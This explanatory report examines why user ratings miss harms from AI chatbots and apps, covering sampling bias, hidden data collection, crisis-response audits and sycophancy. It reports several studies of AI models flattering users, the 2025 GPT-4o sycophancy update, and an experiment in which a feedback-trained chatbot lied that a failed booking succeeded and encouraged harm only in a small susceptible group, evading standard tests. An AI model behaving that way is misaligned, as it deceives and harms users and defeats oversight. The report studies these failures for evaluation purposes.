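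Someone who stops using an app because of a hospital stay disappears from the data just like someone who got bored with it. Relatives can report on behalf of a user who has died, but they often haven't seen the conversation and may not know which app was involved. ChatGPT's feedback buttons are of little use to them because, as Cooper and Zafiroglu point out, a person has to converse with the chatbot before rating it. Apple's rule on ratings likewise excludes people who have never used the product.

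The design Cooper and Zafiroglu examined also stopped users from changing their feedback later. Someone who gave a diet plan a thumbs-up and fell ill a month afterwards could not correct the rating.

### What sampling and weighting can repair

The most direct remedy is to choose users at random and ask them for feedback. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* compared the private satisfaction scores of customers who reviewed with those of customers who did not. It found that unsolicited reviews overrepresented the extremes and that asking for reviews made them more representative. Payment may help too. In an experiment described in *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, people who chose whether to review their employer gave a different spread of ratings from people who had to, and fairly generous payments or an appeal to help others reduced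 the difference.

A random sample works well for measuring common harms. If 5% of users have been harmed and 2,000 randomly chosen users answer honestly, the estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the truth. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a survey of the same size would most likely include nobody affected. A 95% chance of including at least one affected user would require about 30,000 answers, or 300,000 invitations if one in ten people replies. A company could survey more people in groups where it expects more harm. OpenAI found that emotionally expressive use of ChatGPT's voice mode was largely confined to a small group even among heavy users, and that averages across the platform might not reveal its effects.

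Inviting users to a survey at random doesn't make the replies random, because people who are busy, ashamed or very ill can ignore a survey as easily as a thumbs-down button. A company that bars children from its product also can't honestly include them in its sample.

Weighting leaves the feedback as it is and tries to correct for who gave it. If users rate 100 of 10,000 responses, with 34 thumbs-up and 66 thumbs-down, the true share of good responses could be 34%, with users equally likely to rate good and bad ones, or 83%, with users rating 0.41% of the good ones and 3.9% of the bad ones. Both explanations produce the same 100 ratings, so no calculation based on the ratings alone can determine which is correct.

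Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested this problem on a public collection of AI responses, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating users who rated selectively. The raw feedback was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that grouped responses by topic but had no firm information about response rates were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. A model given approximate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users was wrong by 4 to 13 points. They suggest that a company can get the information it needs from its feedback channel, but the example of the 100 ratings suggests that it would also need some responses whose quality it already knew. An error of four points is small enough for tracking satisfaction, but it is hundreds of times larger than the rate of a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

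Some ways of weighting ratings would weaken a safety signal. Columbia Business School, summarising the work of Schoenmueller and colleagues, recommends that platforms give more weight to people who review many products, because their ratings are more representative. A review from a mother who opens an account just to warn about a chatbot would count for less than one from a hobbyist who reviews forty apps a year. A platform could use these weights for the star average and still send every review that describes an injury to a human reader.

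Companies can also look for feedback that users give without meaning to. Nam and colleagues used a language model to label the mood of each user message that followed a reply from the assistant. The model labeled about 8% of all turns as positive or negative, 13 times the share with thumbs ratings, and its labels matched human readers' judgments in 75% of the cases they checked. But a third of the conversations had only one user message, so they had no follow-up to label. The method misses users who read a bad answer and leave for good without replying.

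To learn about users who quit, a company has to contact them and ask why they left. None of the studies of AI feedback described here did this. A follow-up a few weeks later could catch harms that took time to appear, and the company could start with people who quit soon after a conversation that its detectors had flagged. It would need to be careful, because a spouse or an employer might open a message about a user's mental health. The follow-up would also miss users who had died and those whose email addresses were deleted with their accounts. Relatives and people who never used the product aren't on a customer list, so they need a way to report harm that doesn't require an account.

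## Harms that users cannot see

A survey of an AI product's users would miss any harm that nobody had noticed, even if everyone answered honestly. A company may collect data without users' knowledge, or a chatbot may make an error that the user does not know enough to check. Discrimination may show up only when someone compares how the product treats many users. Some failures occur only in situations that few users encounter, and some effects build up too slowly for anyone to connect them with the product. Other harms affect people who have never used it. In most of these cases, safety is a credence attribute, meaning one that users cannot judge even after using the product.

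### Data collection out of sight

Urban VPN Proxy is a free browser extension that hides a user's internet address. It had six million users on Chrome, an average of 4.7 stars and a "Featured" badge from the store, according to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025). On 9 July 2025 its developer released an update that copied whatever people typed into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots, along with the replies. The motive was apparently financial, according to TechRadar's *This Google Chrome extension has been silently stealing every AI prompt*. Researchers at the security company Koi exposed the copying in December, about five months after it began. They found the same code in seven other extensions from the same publisher, and the eight together had over 8 million users.

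Users could tell whether the extension unblocked a website, and the 4.7 stars presumably reflect that. Many of the ratings probably also date from before the update, when the extension was an ordinary privacy tool. The store badges were no better a guide, because seven of the eight extensions had one.

Urban VPN took chats from other companies' AI products, but an AI company can also expose its own customers' chats. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that the AI platform 302.ai had left 17.6 million files in unprotected online storage. They included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Nobody has confirmed that criminals found the files, but customers using the service normally could not have known that the files were exposed.

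Reviewers rarely write about privacy. In *Analysing User Reviews to Identify User Concerns Around Permissions in AI Apps*, Shah, Ullah and colleagues (2026) collected 16.1 million Google Play reviews using a list of 56,682 AI apps. Their classifier identified 20,622 reviews (0.13%) about security or privacy and 6,532 about permissions, which are an app's requests to use things such as the phone's location, contacts or microphone.

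The researchers grouped the permission reviews by content and found that they differed more in attitude than in the type of permission. The largest group was 830 hostile reviews, in which people typically threatened to uninstall the app. In another 664, reviewers asked why an app needed a permission, in 380 they warned others about misuse of data, and in 142 they asked Google to remove the app.

These counts are rough. In a test on 100 reviews, half of them about security, the classifier wrongly flagged about 11 of the 50 unrelated ones. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged more than three million reviews in the full collection, but it flagged only 20,622 in total. The test reviews must have been unlike the rest, so the classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews is unknown. Still, the share of reviews it flagged is close to the 0.15% that Nema and colleagues found earlier in reviews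 of apps in general.

A user sees an app ask for their location but not what the company does with it afterwards. The small number of reviewers who warned of malicious behaviour therefore doesn't show that it is rare, though Shah and colleagues suggest it does. Urban VPN, for example, had a 4.7-star average even though its users had a real reason to worry. Suspicious users can also be wrong, as the Replika reviewers who thought that Luka's staff were watching them through their phone cameras probably were.

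### What a walkthrough finds

A researcher who examines an app methodically can find things that ordinary users have no reason to look for. For *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) searched the Apple and Google stores in October 2025 and identified 489 companion apps. They examined 30 of them: the 10 with the most reviews, 10 drawn at random from the rest of the top tenth, and 10 from the remaining nine-tenths.

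In December one researcher recorded the screen while signing up for each app, opening the menus, sending nine set messages taken from real chatbot conversations, and then trying to delete the chats, the companion and the account. The team also read the privacy policies they could find, which covered 27 of the apps.

Nineteen of those policies stated that the company collects users' conversations with their companions. Nine stated that the company trains AI models on what users write or upload, and 14 were vague about whether it does. Only Grok's policies offered a way to refuse training and keep using the app. According to their Google Play pages, three apps do not encrypt the data they send to the company, which makes it easier to intercept.

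Seven apps asked about sexual or romantic interests, with options such as "secret affair". Of the apps that asked about sexual orientation or interests, only one declared on its store page that it collects sensitive information. A reviewer might mention an odd question at sign-up but probably wouldn't check whether the store's privacy label discloses that the app collects the answer.

Brigham and colleagues relied on what companies disclosed and did not examine their servers, so a walkthrough like theirs would probably have missed Urban VPN's copying. To detect the copying, someone has to record the data leaving the device or read the code.

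### People who never used the product

The walkthroughs also revealed a risk to people who do not use the apps. Fourteen of the 30 apps let users create a companion from a photograph of a real person. Five of the 14 also let users control the companion's body, for example by dressing it in revealing clothes or generating nude images. One app in the sample already offered a companion with the name and photograph of a social media influencer, though the influencer may have agreed to it.

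Brigham and colleagues did not try to make sexual images of a real person, for legal and ethical reasons, so they show what the apps make possible but not how many people have been harmed. A person whose photograph is uploaded may never find out, and the user who uploaded it may well give the app five stars.

### Patterns that no single user can see

Discrimination can be invisible even to the people it affects. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. This happened because the program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Patients could not have detected this bias from their own scores, and the researchers needed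 the records of tens of thousands of people to find it.

Slow effects are hard to notice because users can't compare themselves with how they would have been without the product. Brigham and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues in which 981 people used a chatbot. Those who used it more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways. The trial assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation but not to different amounts of use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. Either way, someone who felt lonelier after a month could easily blame a break-up or a new job.

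Users' own accounts are more favourable. Brigham and colleagues also cite an analysis of posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners, in which 25.4% reported a net benefit and 3.0% described harm. Some of these people probably did benefit, but people who are happy with an AI partner are more likely to join such a community, and those whose lives gradually got worse may not have connected the decline to their AI partner.

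### How chatbots respond to a crisis

Researchers have tested how apps respond to crises more thoroughly than they have tested most hidden harms. In Knysh and Pohrebniak's assessment of six AI mental health apps, psychologists opened new accounts on iPhones in December 2025 and January 2026, searched every menu, typed set messages such as "I want to hurt myself" and tried every hotline link. Each app could earn up to 65 points. The largest shares were 24 for the range of crises covered and the help offered, 13 for hotlines and emergency services, and 12 for how easily a user could reach the help.

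The six apps averaged 24.9 points, and none reached the 41 needed to count as "Good". Wysa scored 40.3, Flourish 29.3, Ash 25.0, Earkick 23.0, Youper 19.0 and Replika 13.0. No app made its crisis information available offline. In Youper, some hotline links did nothing when tapped, one led to a Wikipedia list and another set off a browser security warning. Three of the apps scored zero on access for disabled people. A blind user would discover this fault at once, but most other reviewers would never notice it.

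Every app in the sample had at least 10,000 ratings in Apple's store, so a lack of feedback can't explain why these faults persisted. Knysh and Pohrebniak do not list the apps' average star ratings. One of them works for Elomia Health, which makes a competing chatbot, but anyone can easily confirm many of the faults.

In a larger test, researchers in Wrocław, Poland, measured how 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, responded as a user's messages became more alarming. The messages, adapted from a standard scale of suicide risk, began with "I feel very depressed" and ended with a statement that the user was about to take an overdose. The researchers judged that none of the chatbots responded adequately, rating 15 marginal and 14 inadequate.

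*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) states at one point that 48.28% of the apps failed entirely to direct suicidal users to emergency services. That figure is too high, because 23 of the 29 apps suggested emergency care and only six, or about 21%, did not, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). A chatbot could be inadequate in other ways. One replied, "It's great to see that you're determined!" when the simulated user wrote that they thought they would do it.

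Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country. Even after the researchers named a country, only slightly more than half of the chatbots gave the correct local number, according to Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*. Few people know their local crisis line's number, so someone in Poland might learn that a number was wrong only by dialling it. Many of the apps defaulted to American numbers, so an American reviewer testing them could have missed the problem.

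Users also can't tell whether an app built on a well-known AI model has the same safeguards as the model's own website. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions about suicide. They asked each question 100 times through each model's public website and 100 times through its API, which other companies use to build products on the model, and collected 30,000 responses in total.

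For the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, the models gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% through the API. Companies can add their own safeguards, so the apps people use probably fall somewhere between these figures. But someone who trusts a homework app because they've heard good things about the model inside it may get much weaker protection than the model's website provides.

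Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It found that in obvious crises, recent models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Most were still too willing to help with requests such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A user who gets the note they asked for has no obvious reason to press thumbs-down.

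### Why reviewers rarely report these failures

Most people never tell a chatbot that they are suicidal. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Yet the chatbot's crisis response matters to many people. According to KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, OpenAI engineers told the psychiatrist Thomas Insel that 5% to 10% of users, or about 40 to 80 million people, relied on ChatGPT for mental health support.

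Rarity is a weaker explanation for apps that specialise in mental health. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* followed 650 adults with clinical symptoms who used a mental health chatbot. Within 30 days, 172 (26.5%) set off at least one alert for suicide risk. Some alerts came from questionnaires, so fewer people had raised the subject in conversation. Even so, many users of such an app will see how it responds to a crisis.

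Those users may not recognise a poor response, especially if the chatbot is otherwise pleasant to talk to. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, raters playing two troubled young people found that most of the five chatbots conversed well, but the chatbots earned only 31 of 80 possible points for monitoring and assessing risk.

Suppose a mental health app mishandles disclosures of suicidal thoughts from 1,000 users. If one in a hundred of those users writes a review, and one in five of the reviewers recognises and describes the failure, two reviews will report it. An expert posing as a user could find the same fault in an afternoon.

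### How late hidden harms come to light

Hidden harms can do lasting damage before anyone discovers them. Defenders of public feedback can reply that many come out eventually, because researchers find leaks, journalists investigate and users compare notes. Outsiders caught Urban VPN within five months, for example, but uninstalling the extension could not get back the private conversations the company had already collected. Discrimination can take longer to find. Obermeyer and colleagues published their results in 2019 using patient records from 2013 to 2015.

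Users who compare their results can draw attention to a possible harm much faster, but they can rarely establish whether it is real. In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. New York's financial regulator opened an inquiry within days. In March 2021, after reviewing data on nearly 400,000 applicants, it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

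Outsiders also have to choose which products to investigate. Brigham and colleagues report that earlier research on companion apps concentrated on Character.AI and Replika. Most of the other apps they identified may never attract a journalist or a security researcher. A buyer or regulator who wants to find hidden harms sooner needs a different method for each kind.

| Harm | Why reviewers miss it | Method suited to finding it |
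|---|---|---|
| Hidden data collection | It happens in background code or on a company's servers | Record the data leaving the device, and audit the code and servers |
| Errors that users cannot check | Users lack the expert or local knowledge | Have experts compare answers with a reliable reference, in each country where people use the product |
| Discrimination across many users | Each person sees only their own result | Compare results for large groups, or for test accounts that differ in one trait |
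| Failures in rare situations | Few users ever trigger them | Simulate those situations, and repeat the tests after every update |
| Delayed effects | They build up slowly and have other possible causes | Follow users for months alongside a comparison group |
| Harm to people who never used the product | They have no account and may not know about it | Test the product for misuse, and let people report harm without an account |

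## Harmful behaviour that users rate highly

Harm that nobody notices barely changes a product's ratings, but some harmful behaviour raises them because people enjoy it at the time. In chatbots the main example is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when this is inaccurate or against the users' own interests. A man who has quarrelled with his sister might ask a chatbot whether he was in the right, be told that he was, and press thumbs-up. If his sister stops seeing him as a result, he will find out months later and may never connect it to the chatbot's answer. His rating is sincere, unlike a manipulated vote on a model leaderboard, so a filter for fake feedback would not remove it.

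### How training on approval strengthens a fault

Developers can also use ratings to change the product. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones. If the score includes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even a slight preference for flattery among users can make the model more flattering with each round of training.

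In an invented example, 20% of a chatbot's replies flatter the user and 80% are candid. Users approve of 80% of the flattering replies and 70% of the candid ones. Suppose each round of training makes each kind of reply more or less common in proportion to its approval rate. After n rounds,

flattering replies / candid replies = (20 / 80) × (0.80 / 0.70)ⁿ

After ten rounds the ratio is about 0.95, so 49% of replies are flattering. The overall approval rate has risen from 72% to 75%, so a developer who watched only that number would think the chatbot had improved.

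Real training usually combines several scores, and the result depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose a score designed by experts favours the candid reply by 0.3 points, while users' thumbs favour the flattering one by 0.5. If w is the weight on the thumbs, the candid reply wins as long as

0.3(1 − w) > 0.5w

which holds until w reaches 0.375. Two changes that each add 0.2 to w would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would make flattery the winning reply. OpenAI's explanation of its best-known mistake with ChatGPT is similar.

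### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

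Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, though none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and analysts compare their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the update.

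The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

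User feedback therefore helped to cause the fault and then to expose it. OpenAI doesn't say how much users' complaints contributed compared with its internal signals, but the form of the feedback probably mattered. The A/B tests counted approvals. After the launch, people could describe what the chatbot had told them, and others could recognise the same behaviour in their own conversations. Far more people were also using the model, and for more purposes.

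Supporters of public feedback can fairly count this as a success, since users helped reveal within days a fault that had passed the company's tests. But the fault was unusually easy to see because the chatbot's manner changed for many people at once. Fewer people would have noticed the same change if it had come in small steps over a year. Advocates of expert testing can also point out that some testers had sensed a problem before the launch and that OpenAI now regrets overruling them.

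It is uncertain how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI writes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift, but it does not report training the same update without that reward for comparison.

### What flattery does to the people who receive it

OpenAI knew whether people liked the update but not how the flattery affected them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured both whether people liked sycophantic AI and how it affected them.

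The researchers first measured how common the behaviour was. They put 11,587 personal questions and statements to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. A language model then judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or was thinking of doing. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

That figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, which makes it larger than it sounds. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models 48 points more, or about 87%. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases and the human rate was zero. (The researchers had chosen only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.)

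The endorsement rates count only replies that took a clear side. For 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act in 47% of those replies on average. But the typical model took a clear side on only 1,432 of the statements, so explicit endorsements made up roughly one in ten of all replies. Developers have since released newer models, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation to the next but has not disappeared. People's reactions to flattery are less likely to have changed.

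Three experiments with 2,405 American participants tested those reactions. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply was warm or neutral in style, and the other varied whether it was labelled as written by a human or an AI. In the third, people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The table compares participants who received flattering replies with those who received critical ones.

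| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Neither the style of the reply they had received nor whether it was labelled as AI-written made a significant difference to these effects, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it.

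Participants nonetheless rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the experiments where they knew they were dealing with an AI, they trusted the flattering AI's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". These differences are modest, but 800 people were enough to detect them, and a company can run an A/B test on many thousands. A company that judged the two versions by user ratings would probably choose the flattering one.

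The experiments have limits as evidence of harm. They had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right, and so had good reason not to apologise. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether any relationship suffered.

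### Approval in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, examines conversations between Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and people who were not taking part in an experiment. It used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by "disempowerment potential", meaning whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with the AI's judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. This covers more than flattery, but emphatic agreement was the most common way in which Claude risked distorting beliefs.

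Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, about 1 in 1,300 conversations could severely distort the user's beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 their value judgments, and about 1 in 6,000 their actions. Milder cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations, depending on the type. At the severe rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. In some of the worst conversations, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

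Most of those 1.5 million conversations had no rating, so the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This was true of all three types and consistent across subjects.

When users give harmful conversations a thumbs-down less often than harmless ones, a reviewer who looks for harm among the thumbs-down conversations will find less of it than by reading conversations at random. In a hypothetical example, users rate 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. They give a thumbs-down to 25% of the harmless ones and 20% of the harmful ones. The thumbs-down set then contains 2,475 harmless conversations and 20 harmful ones, so 0.8% of it is harmful, compared with 1% of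 all the conversations.

Approval fell below average in one group of cases, where users appeared to have acted on the AI's advice or adopted its value judgments. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The lower approval is only weak evidence that people correct their ratings once they see the consequences, because the researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally give fewer thumbs-up. The result doesn't show how people who acted on the advice without mentioning it would have rated the conversation.

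Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average approval. Some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most showed no regret.

The researchers interpret the ratings cautiously, because few users choose to give them. A thumbs-up applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the practical help and ignored the flattery. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers suggest that the pattern may reflect short-term preferences that conflict with people's long-term interests, or that people may simply want to defer to an AI. The classifications measure potential harm, which many of these users may never have suffered.

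Another of their experiments weakens the case that training on human preferences must make such behaviour worse. Developers often train a preference model to predict which reply people would favour, then use its predictions as the reward. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw a model into taking over the user's judgment, collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This selection did not change the rate of harmful replies much. The broader reward seems to have removed most of the bias in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it did not teach the model to avoid the behaviour.

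### Models that singled out susceptible users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a chatbot to gain users' approval could make it behave harmfully only towards certain people.

"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on feedback from users simulated by a second language model. Each round of training made the chatbot more likely to produce conversations like the highest-rated ones and less likely to produce conversations like the lowest-rated ones. In one setting, simulated users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it for themselves, so the chatbot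 learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in simulated users who wanted encouragement.

The researchers then set up the therapy users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded good advice. The trained chatbot used hints in users' descriptions of themselves to tell the two groups apart, encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the others sensible answers. This would barely affect an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it.

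Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but it began talking users out of the trip instead.

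These users were artificial, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people would give it. The later results from Claude suggest that some do. The models were also small and are now old, though the same thing happened with Google's larger, 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

### What happens to ratings when companies add restrictions

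If users reward harmful behaviour, ratings should fall when a company removes it. Replika is the clearest case. In early February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without announcing the change. The chatbot began changing the subject when users sent sexual messages.

One-star reviews on Google Play surged after the restriction. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reported that they had lowered the app's average to 3.3 in the writer's region and apparently to 2.6 in Sweden, but it gives no earlier average to show the size of the fall. Namvarpour and colleagues found that complaints of sexual harassment dropped sharply after the same restriction, so one kind of harm became less common while the star average got worse.

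Reddit posts allow a better comparison over time. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used software to classify the mood of 12,793 posts in Replika communities from January and February 2023. Before the update, users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards, they wrote 141 negative and 60 positive. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one point over the same dates in 2022. A different Replika update in June 2023 produced no such rise, so people were not just complaining because the app had changed.

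These users had reasons to be angry besides losing something harmful. Many had freely chosen and paid for a subscription that included erotic role-play. In a survey of 101 users by De Freitas and colleagues, people reported feeling closer to their Replika than to a close friend. Some described the change as the loss of a partner, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. The sudden restriction may itself have harmed people. If so, the bad reviews were partly a genuine safety signal about how Luka had made the change.

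In response to their protests, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version in late March. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledged that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful", according to Motherboard. Luka gave way to the users who were most attached to the old behaviour but kept the restriction for people who joined later.

The evidence on Character.AI is weaker. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported the company's October 2025 announcement that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. A year later, the app averaged 2.3 stars on Google Play and 4.3 in Apple's American store, according to *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a software comparison page. Reviewers in October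 2026 complained about face and identity checks, but also about frequent advertisements and chats that would not load.

These averages don't show that the ban lowered the app's ratings, because there is no reliable figure from before the ban to compare them with. 404 Media reports that the company also introduced new limits on free use, many advertisements, new content filters and age checks, and replaced popular models. Google gives extra weight to recent ratings, which may explain part of the two-star gap between the stores, but the recent anger could be mostly about advertisements.

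A buyer who sees a companion app's rating fall should find out what changed before concluding that the app has become more dangerous. App stores that promote highly rated apps may make developers reluctant to add restrictions.

### Asking later, and asking about harm

People can approve of a product in the moment and judge it differently on reflection. When Character.AI announced its ban, one self-described minor called the app addictive and wrote that "having it taken away is for the better", in a comment quoted by Harrison Dupré of the news site Futurism. The commenter had tried to quit and failed, so their daily use would have looked like satisfaction.

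One remedy is to ask users for a rating days or weeks after the conversation, when they know more about how the advice turned out. The evidence for this is indirect. Approval was low among Claude users who expressed regret, which suggests that some people would change their minds. *Who's in Charge?* also cites two randomised trials of the psychological effects of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. A good first impression may therefore not predict later results well. But delayed ratings would miss users who still believed something false, and they may be among those at greatest risk.

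A company could test the idea by giving two versions of a chatbot to randomly chosen users, asking for a rating at once and asking again a month later whether they regretted following its advice. To detect a difference d between two versions when about a share p of users report regret, the usual rule of thumb for the number of replies needed per version is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

If 4% of users regret following one version's advice and 5% regret following the other's, p is 0.045, d is 0.01 and n is about 6,900. If one person in ten replies, the company would have to contact about 69,000 users of each version. A company with a major chatbot could easily do this, but most new apps don't have enough users.

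Another option is to ask about harm separately. When clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study scored harmlessness apart from their overall preference, the most preferred model had the most failures. Ordinary users may not make that distinction, since Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the flattering chatbot's integrity more. Asking them whether a reply was honest or harmful would probably have produced the wrong answer. It seems more promising to ask about events, such as whether the user has stopped taking a medicine, lost money or broken off contact with someone since the conversation. An analyst could then compare the answers between versions of the chatbot without relying on users to decide whether it was to blame.

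Until someone tests what happens when delayed answers are used as a training reward, it is safer to use them only to check the trained model. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long-term results improve, because a model could learn to influence what people report later as well as what they feel now. Their own attempts to train over longer conversations were too unstable to test this.

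Developers can also test for sycophancy without asking users. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require such tests before release. Their Reddit posts could serve as one, since a model that sides with the writer in half of them is clearly too agreeable. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let interested users try some updates early. These volunteers may spot faults that staff miss, but their approval should count for less than their complaints because they will be people who like trying new versions of ChatGPT.

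## How many reviews are fake and what they do

A manipulated review, usually called a fake, is one that someone buys, invents, or posts to promote or damage a product. These reviews come from people a developer has paid, rivals posing as customers, or automated accounts that may post AI-written text. They differ from the five-star ratings of users whom a chatbot flatters, because those users have at least used the product.

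People who quote figures for fake reviews often confuse the share a store removed, the share an analyst found suspicious, and the share that were actually fake. Only the last is the prevalence, and nobody can count it directly because a well-written fake looks like a genuine review.

### What a removal rate shows

A store's filter catches some fakes, misses others and removes some genuine reviews by mistake. If p is the prevalence of fakes, r the filter's recall and e the share of genuine reviews it removes in error,

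removed share = p × r + (1 − p) × e

Suppose a store removes 15% of the reviews submitted to it, and never removes a genuine one. If it catches every fake, 15% of submitted reviews were fake and all the remaining ones are genuine. If it catches only half the fakes, 30% of submitted reviews were fake, and so are about 18% of the reviews that shoppers see. The estimate is lower if the store also removes some genuine reviews. If it catches half the fakes but removes 5% of genuine reviews, about 22% of submitted reviews were fake, and about a quarter of the reviews it removed were genuine.

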